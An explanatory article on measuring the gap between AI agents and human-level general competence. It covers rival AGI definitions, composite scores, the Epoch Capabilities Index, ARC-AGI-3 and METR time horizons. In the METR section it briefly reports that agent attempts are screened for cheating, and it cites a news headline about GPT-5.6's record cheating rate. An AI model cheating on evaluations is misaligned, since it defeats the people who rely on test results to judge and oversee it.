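# The gap between current AI agents and human-level general competence

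## What human-level general competence means

An AI system has human-level general competence if it can do the range of mental work people do, including unfamiliar work, to a stated human standard. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers have never agreed on the standard. The disagreement hardly mattered for decades, because every AI system fell short of every serious version of the standard, but it matters in 2026 because the best systems come close to some versions and clearly miss others.

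According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis over ten days in November 2026. The hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. Models of the same generation do much worse at routine office work. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers routine business processes.

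People draw opposite conclusions from the same results. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society pointed out that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

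### Models, agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. The model writes an answer, a proof or a program by adding one predicted fragment after another. On its own, it only produces output.

An AI agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. It runs inside software called a scaffold, or harness, which gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

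The scaffold can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an agent receives no instructions and has to work out the goal by exploring. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. We therefore can't say how good a model is without specifying its scaffold. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that adding a tool can make a system count as more capable even if the model hasn't changed.

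### Which human, which tasks, how reliably

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to be highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets the bar above human performance at paid work, but doesn't specify which humans. OpenAI's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", which specifies neither the tasks nor which humans. The charter's wording seems to include physical work such as plumbing and nursing, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, doubted that OpenAI intended this, since it had closed its robotics division in 2021. Their larger objection is to defining AGI by economic value. Some intelligent activity has no clear price, and a capable system earns nothing if law or custom prevents people from deploying it.

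Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it can do). A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical ability adds to generality but isn't required. The comparison group depends on the task, so writing in English is measured only against people who are literate and fluent in English.

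Critics have found gaps in the scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, they did so because they objected to Morris and colleagues treating generality as a binary choice between narrow and general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the choice of benchmarks and any later revisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework, and that this laboratory also builds the systems to be graded.

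Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who co-wrote the framework, prefers a simpler bar. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he describes "minimal AGI" as an agent able to "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A lower bar would admit systems that fail at things anyone would expect of a person, and a much higher one would exclude many people. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have managed, including new physical theories and great symphonies. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, uses "AGI" on its own for something closer to full AGI. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive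 at general relativity. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take the 99th percentile of skilled adults as the level to prepare for. Legg remarks that people with very different timelines often agree about what will happen and differ only over what to call AGI.

The business professor Ethan Mollick uses a narrower range of tasks and a higher human standard. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines an AGI as being on a par with "most human experts at most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". Mollick acknowledges that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. The forecasting panel LEAP sets a still higher human standard and adds a cost limit. Its AGI must outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times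 what a person costs. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares LEAP's wording with a rival forecast that has no definition.

Most of these definitions leave out reliability. An exception is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition, as given in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which requires an AGI to be about as reliable as human intelligence, or more so. The omission matters because good average performance can hide errors that are hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the common experience of getting a correct answer to one prompt and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same. If a system is right nine times in ten and flags the tenth case, a person has to check only that answer. If it flags nothing, the person has to check all ten and loses much of the time the system saved.

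Legg's own test is the strictest on this point. A system would first face a battery of perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and one failure would disqualify it. Then a team with full access to its internals would spend a month or two looking for any typical mental task it cannot do. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, had expected a pass mark somewhat below 100%, because individual people are uneven too. That is reasonable, since a rule of no failures over thousands of tasks, taken literally, would exclude most people.

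### Two hard examples

Consider two hypothetical systems. The first outdoes every living mathematician and performs at expert level on most desk tasks that take a few hours, but it cannot learn a new job over a month. On day thirty it still makes the mistakes it made on day one. The second equals an average office worker at everything, including learning, but excels at nothing.

| Definition | Which human | Which tasks | Mathematics system | Office system |
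|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unspecified | Most paid work | Passes if "work" means tasks, fails if it means jobs | Fails: it equals people and does not outperform them |
| "Competent AGI" from Morris and colleagues | Median adult with the relevant skill | Most non-physical tasks, with learning | Fails if learning is compulsory | Passes on everyday tasks, fails on specialist ones |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical person | All typical mental tasks | Fails | Passes |
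| Hassabis's AGI | Human level, up to Einstein | Broad range of mental abilities | Fails | Fails the Einstein Test |
| Mollick's AGI | Most experts | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Passes | Fails |

Each system meets either Legg's definition or Mollick's, but not both. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the mathematics system and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. The result under minimal AGI is the clearest in the table because Legg uses the same example of a new employee, who need not know everything on arrival but has to learn the job over time. In late 2025, Legg counted this kind of learning among the things AI systems did badly.

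Some of the other entries are less secure. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, yet they leave open whether any particular task must always be on the list. Their comparison group also changes from task to task, which makes the office system's entry less certain. An average office worker translates far worse than the median translator and drafts contracts far worse than the median lawyer. If specialist tasks make up most of the list, no human has ever been a Competent general intelligence. The mathematics system might conceivably pass the Einstein Test without the breadth that Hassabis's definition requires, so passing the test may not mean meeting the definition.

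### Why the gap has no single size

Both the mathematics system and today's real systems have what researchers call a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes this profile as unlike any human's. Language models have broader factual knowledge than any person but remain surprisingly limited in some abilities that seem elementary in people.

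To compress a profile into one number, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. If a system scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its overall score is *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …, where the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose there are only two abilities, mathematics and learning a job, scored as percentiles of the human population. The mathematics system scores 100 and 5, and the office system scores 50 and 50. With equal weights of 0.5, the mathematics system leads by 52.5 to 50. If the weight on mathematics drops to 0.4, the mathematics system trails by 43 to 50. The ranking flips at a weight of about 0.47, and the test results don't show whether the right weight is above or below that.

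Adding up scores also requires deciding whether exceptional ability in one area makes up for inability in another. If scores above the human median earn no extra credit, the mathematics system's 100 counts as 50, and it trails the office system whenever job-learning has any weight. Legg's rule that one failure disqualifies a system goes further and removes the need for weights, but it treats a system with one failure the same as a system with a hundred. The share of tasks passed depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. The comparison between two systems is the same under any positive weights only when one is at least as good as the other at everything.

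The choice of weighting matters less for people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so almost any weighting ranks them in a similar order. Psychologists based their concept of general intelligence on this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the psychological literature.

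Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, explicitly weight ten abilities at 10% each and use a well-educated adult as the standard. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting ten mental faculties separately, with no total. For each faculty, they would give the percentage of people a system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They think a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do. Separate scores are more informative than a total, but they still require weights, because each faculty's score combines results from many tasks.

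### Tests, tasks and jobs

Much of the disagreement over how close AI is to human competence comes from confusing three claims. The first is that a system passed a test, meaning that it reached a certain score on fixed questions under fixed conditions. The AI researcher François Chollet has long objected that such scores measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, and are weak evidence of the ability to handle anything new. Burnell and colleagues, who design such tests, warn that these cannot replace trying a system on the actual workflow.

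Saying that a system can do a task is a stronger claim, because it means the system can turn real materials into something a client or manager can use. But another person has usually picked the task, described it, gathered the files and stood ready to check the result. Holding a job includes most of that other person's work. An employee notices what needs doing, asks when instructions are unclear, remembers what went wrong before, and gets on with colleagues. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test" based on the jobs people are paid to do. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ranks this test as more demanding than a "robot college student test", in which a machine would enrol at a university and earn a degree.

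An agent that does well on individual tasks may still fail at a job made up of them. Suppose that an agent completes each task correctly 95% of the time, and that a month's project needs twenty tasks in a row, each depending on the one before. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the probability that the whole project is correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An employee with the same error rate who notices and fixes most mistakes will do far better. Nor does a low test score show that someone can't do a job, since a competent accountant might score zero on FrontierMath. Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2 as the founder of a small business stopped at a demonstration, before there were any customers to serve, so it is evidence about performance on a task but not about the job of running a business.

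## Scoring general ability with a single number

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a method for giving any AI system an "AGI score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% means that it matches a well-educated adult in every ability on their list. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. The project's website has no scores for 2026 models, so these scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current AI.

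The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Over more than a century, psychologists gave people many kinds of mental test and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory sorts the results into three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten equally weighted abilities from the middle level and adapted human tests of the narrow skills. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each, and a question in the common-sense part asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

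| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, current affairs | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding an unstated rule, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
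| Working memory | Updating a list in mind, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining a story, a procedure or a user's preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong with a picture, spatial reasoning | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
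| Speed | Reading, copying, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's worst result was a zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it. An employee relies on this ability to learn a job. Newer systems partly work around the problem. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes during long sessions and search for earlier events. A tester would have to decide whether searching notes counts as remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to test underlying abilities because a system can often complete a task by compensating for an ability it lacks, so the notes would probably earn little credit under their approach, though an employer who only wants the agent to stop repeating a mistake might give them full credit.

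The score also has a ceiling for each ability. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics at the level of an educated adult, so none of the research mathematics that AI has done since could add a point. This design is reasonable for measuring breadth, but it means the score can stay the same while AI changes a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

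### Averages and weak links

A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score 90%. If the tenth ability were long-term memory storage, the system would be highly capable but unable to form lasting memories, and few people would consider it 90% of the way to an adult's general competence.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses without limit. In people, abilities depend on one another: reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs somewhere to put what one has learned. Fourati therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages known as generalised means. For *n* abilities with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the generalised mean is

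*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

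Suppose a system scores 100 in five abilities and 10 in the other five. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 55. The geometric mean is the square root of 100 × 10, or about 32, and the harmonic mean is 10 / (5/100 + 5/10), or about 18. The same scores can therefore put the system more than halfway to 100 or less than a fifth of the way, depending on which mean is used.

Fourati doesn't pick one value of *p*. The coherence-based measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values from −1 to 1, or ½∫*M*ₚ d*p* between those limits. For the system in the example it comes to about 33.5. For GPT-5 it comes to 24% and for GPT-4 to 7%, against the ordinary averages of 58% and 27% that Fourati starts from. (Hendrycks and colleagues give 57% for GPT-5, and the difference of a point doesn't matter here.)

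GPT-5's overall score of 24% depends heavily on how the formula treats zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes every generalised mean with *p* at or below 0 equal zero too. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a floor of about one in a million, but psychology gives no reason to choose that value. If the floor were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 39%, and its overall score from 24% to about 36%. The measure is thus very sensitive to the difference between lacking an ability and barely having it, which is about the hardest difference for a test to detect.

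Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, where versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and because the puzzles have since stopped being hard, with OpenAI reporting a score of 95% for GPT-6 Astra.

The objection to plain averages is a good one, and which mean to use depends on how the skills being scored combine. If a firm sells ten unrelated services, each done from start to finish by someone with the relevant skill, good work on one service brings in money whatever happens on the others, so the arithmetic mean fits. In sales work, revenue depends on the number of customers reached, times the share who listen, times the share who buy, so halving any of these halves the total. The geometric mean ranks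 salespeople correctly if the scores measure those quantities.

The harmonic mean suits a project with ten equal stages done in sequence, where each score is the speed on one stage. The total time is the sum of the stage times, so the slow stages take up nearly all of it. A system that works at speed 100 on half the stages and speed 10 on the other half has an overall speed of about 18. Doubling its speed on the fast stages would raise this only to about 19. For some jobs, only the lowest score matters. For example, an interpreter who can't hear can't do the job, however good their other skills are.

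How far one ability can substitute for another also depends on whether other people are available to help. A system that forgets everything overnight can still prove a theorem, because the whole problem fits into one long session and the notes from it. If the same system manages a client's account for a year, someone else will have to remember the client.

### Merging benchmarks into an index

One way to score general ability is to start from the tests that AI developers already use, rather than from a theory of human abilities. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that these benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. So a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common.

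The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. It gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve: a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and models far below or above it score near 0% or 100%. The slope determines how quickly the score climbs in between. Epoch's software searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If model A outscores model B on an old benchmark, and model C outscores model A on a newer one, the fit can place C above B even if B and C have no benchmark in common. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a rating.

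The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every new result goes into the same fit, so a model's rating can shift a little without the model being retested.

GPT-6 Astra went to the top of the index when it came out in September 2026. Its rating was 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A two-point lead is small, because Epoch AI's 90% error ranges for the leading models of mid-2026 are about six points wide. By November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places. The best rating has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rise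 for models without such reasoning at 6 points a year.

Epoch calculates separate ratings from mathematics and software benchmarks, using the same scale. A mathematics rating of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general rating of 170. Astra had that rating in mathematics but 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 reached 167. So which model is better depends on the subject, and the general rating depends on how many tests of each subject it includes. OpenAI's own launch table includes another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranks the two models in the opposite order from Epoch's general rating, with Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Astra at 61.2.

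The ECI scale has no mark for human level, and adding one would be harder than just giving people the tests. The formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty, which works only if the tests that are hard for one test-taker are hard for the others too. This roughly holds among language models but fails badly between models and people. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems almost no one could solve, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that members of the public can work out with no training. No single pair of difficulty values for these two benchmarks could fit both Sol and an ordinary person. A human rating would be high or low depending on which kind of test Epoch had collected more of.

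Combining a mathematician's score on the mathematics with an office worker's score on the games would produce a human score that no one person achieved. Reaching some round number on the index would not establish human-level ability either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two highest-rated models both fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own tasks.

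### When AI passes a test of the gap

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, looks for tasks that untrained people can do and AI can't. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public had to solve each task in ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also defines AGI by comparison with people, as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, just as efficiently.

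ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. To measure human performance, the ARC Prize Foundation tested 458 people in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco, where each person could try a game only once. According to its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation dropped or revised games that were too difficult. The score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

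The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that each game had some players who solved it. Across the 25 games that the foundation has made public, 145 of 342 attempts in total succeeded, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 players did. The human baseline used for scoring also leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, so a system that scores 100% does much better than a typical visitor to the testing centre.

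GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in spring 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% after its release in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold and 99.9% on the other scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

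With the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning turned off, far above its best result with the standard scaffold. Much of what had looked like an inability to learn the games was apparently trouble retaining what it had already worked out. This fits GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage, and it shows that changing the software around a model can make up for such a weakness, at least over the length of a game.

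ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. In small, closed environments, it is no longer true that AI needs far more experience than a person to work out an unfamiliar set of rules, though this was a reasonable claim before September.

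ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI. It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove that a system was one. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them changes by chance. More generally, a test made of things that people can do is much better at showing that a gap exists than at showing that it has closed, because a system that passes may still lack human abilities that the test doesn't cover.

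A fair objection is that if test designers always look for whatever AI still does badly, the newest test will always show a large gap, even if AI does badly at little else. How hard the designers had to search and how long each new test lasts would then be more informative than the latest score. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. For its next benchmark, the foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Few members of the public could do either in a 90-minute session, so such a benchmark would no longer compare AI with what people find easy.

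### Why points on these scales have no fixed size

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and GPT-5 came out 29 months later with an AGI score 30 points higher. At that rate, a system would gain the remaining 43 points in about three and a half years and reach 100% in early 2029. This projection makes sense only if each of the last 43 points represents as much progress as each of the 30 before.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Temperature is measured on a scale of this kind, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks lack this property. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than someone who gets 4, but calling that person 50% better would be absurd.

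According to Lewis, two steps separate a test score from what people want to know. The first is from the score to the trait the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions. The second is from that trait to mathematical ability in the broad sense. A ranking can remain correct even if these connections are loose, but the sizes of the differences remain correct only if the connections are almost exact, and with AI they are far from exact.

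The ECI's formula turns benchmark scores into distances in capability, but those distances depend on an S-shaped curve that Epoch chose by convention. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as about one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as about two. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data just as well.

Lewis admits that changing the curve in this way wouldn't alter the broad picture. A bigger difficulty is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Researchers could try to build benchmarks that all had the same slope, which would make the units equal. But those units would still measure how likely a model is to answer benchmark questions correctly, and how that relates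 to capability would be just as uncertain.

This matters for the claim that progress sped up in 2024. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers also released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models are good at. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separate models more sharply. The faster rise in the index could partly reflect this change in the tests, or it could equally be real, with the formula correctly allowing for the steeper slopes. Lewis doesn't claim to have shown which.

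Epoch is more hopeful about its units, saying that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. But impressiveness is an unreliable standard. An early version of the index rated the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had thought the earlier jump was larger. The paper behind the index suggested that frequent releases in between had made GPT-5 seem less impressive, or that the data on older models were too sparse. Both explanations are plausible, but there is no independent measure of capability to show whether the index or the public was wrong.

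Other scales have the same problem. A time horizon, the length of task an agent can finish, is measured in minutes, a natural unit, but an agent that can finish tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable.

Lewis's argument undermines "AI is hitting a wall" just as much as "AI is improving exponentially", but some comparisons still hold. GPT-6 Astra, at 166, is a better model than GPT-5, at 150, on almost any reading. Rough comparisons between gaps also hold. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where everyone can see that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland, although nobody can say how many times further. Similarly, Astra and Fable 5.1 are much closer to each other than either is to GPT-4. An ECI rating also remains useful for predicting how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken, because that only requires the formula to fit.

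For most other purposes, Lewis recommends asking about something countable instead of capability in general. Someone worried about computer attacks can look at recorded incidents and the price of insurance against them. Someone worried about jobs can look at unemployment, since a doubling would be bad whatever the right scale for intelligence is.

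## Measuring agents by the length of the tasks they finish

Most benchmark scores mean little to anyone who doesn't know the benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring agents in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts take on tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

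METR chose to measure length because agents at the time usually knew enough to carry out each step of a task but had trouble stringing many steps together, according to its announcement of the paper (2025). Hours are also easy to understand, which probably helped make METR's chart of horizons against release dates famous. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer adds that people who post the chart often mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, but a set of software tasks is limited evidence for that.

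### From a set of tasks to a number of hours

Until November 2026, METR used Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The examples in Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) range from looking up a fact to writing a function or training a classifier. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

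The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

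METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

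To test an agent, METR chooses a scaffold, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, and has the agent attempt every task in the suite six times. Earlier evaluations used about eight attempts per task, according to Epoch AI. Software and people review the attempts for cheating, and METR checks that the agent didn't simply run out of tokens. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success on a task depends on the human time *t* as follows:

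P(success) = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A program finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve, but with an abstract difficulty rating instead of human time.

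Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, and take *β* = 0.6 for illustration. The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which σ(*x*) = 0.8, so *x* must be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Then log₂(40/*t*) = 1.386/0.6 ≈ 2.31, and *t* = 40/2^2.31, or about 8 hours. The same formula gives the agent a 96% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of finishing a task of four working weeks.

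For 99% reliability, the formula gives a task length of only about 12 minutes, but this isn't a reliable measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Still, the figure shows how much the task length depends on choosing 50% reliability. A fair description of this agent's task length could be "a working week", "a day" or "a few minutes", depending on how serious a failure would be for the person using it.

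The 80% horizon also depends on the curve's slope. With *β* = 1.2, an agent with the same 40-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 18 hours. Real agents can have flatter curves than either example. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

### What the hours refer to

The hours in an agent's 40-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the tasks, not the time the agent can work by itself. The name suggests the second meaning, and 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes METR's test that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would write and revise.

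According to METR, a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length means something between always succeeding on half of them and having a 50% chance on each. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for users than an even chance on every task, because they can learn from experience which tasks to give the agent. It also means that trying again helps with only some of the failures.

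### The record from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, slightly more than tripling each year. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. GPT-2 had the shortest horizon, at two seconds.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks. The number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 of the models again. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from the 4 hours 50 minutes cited in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) to 5 hours 20 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although neither model had changed.

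| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
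| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The trend since 2019 still had a doubling time of seven months, though METR had not retested the earliest models. The recent trend changed more, with the doubling time falling from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. These doubling times fell because the estimates for older models went down while those for newer models went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Claims about acceleration therefore depend in good part on which tasks are in the suite.

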